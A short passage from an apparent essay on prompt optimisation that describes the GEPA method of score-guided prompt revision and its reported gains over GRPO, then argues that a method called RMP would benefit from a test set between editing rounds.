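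There is better evidence that models can improve prompts when they have scores to work with. In *GEPA* (2025), by Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues, a model reads records of a system's performance on some tasks, along with feedback, and proposes a revised prompt. The system then tries the new prompt on a small batch of tasks. If the prompt does better, it joins a pool of candidates for further revision. In the first version of the paper, this method beat GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model itself, by 10% on average over four tasks, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

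RMP has no such test between edits. Adding a small test set to the loop would be a modest change and would let Zhang and colleagues measure whether the prompt is better after five rounds of editing than after one.
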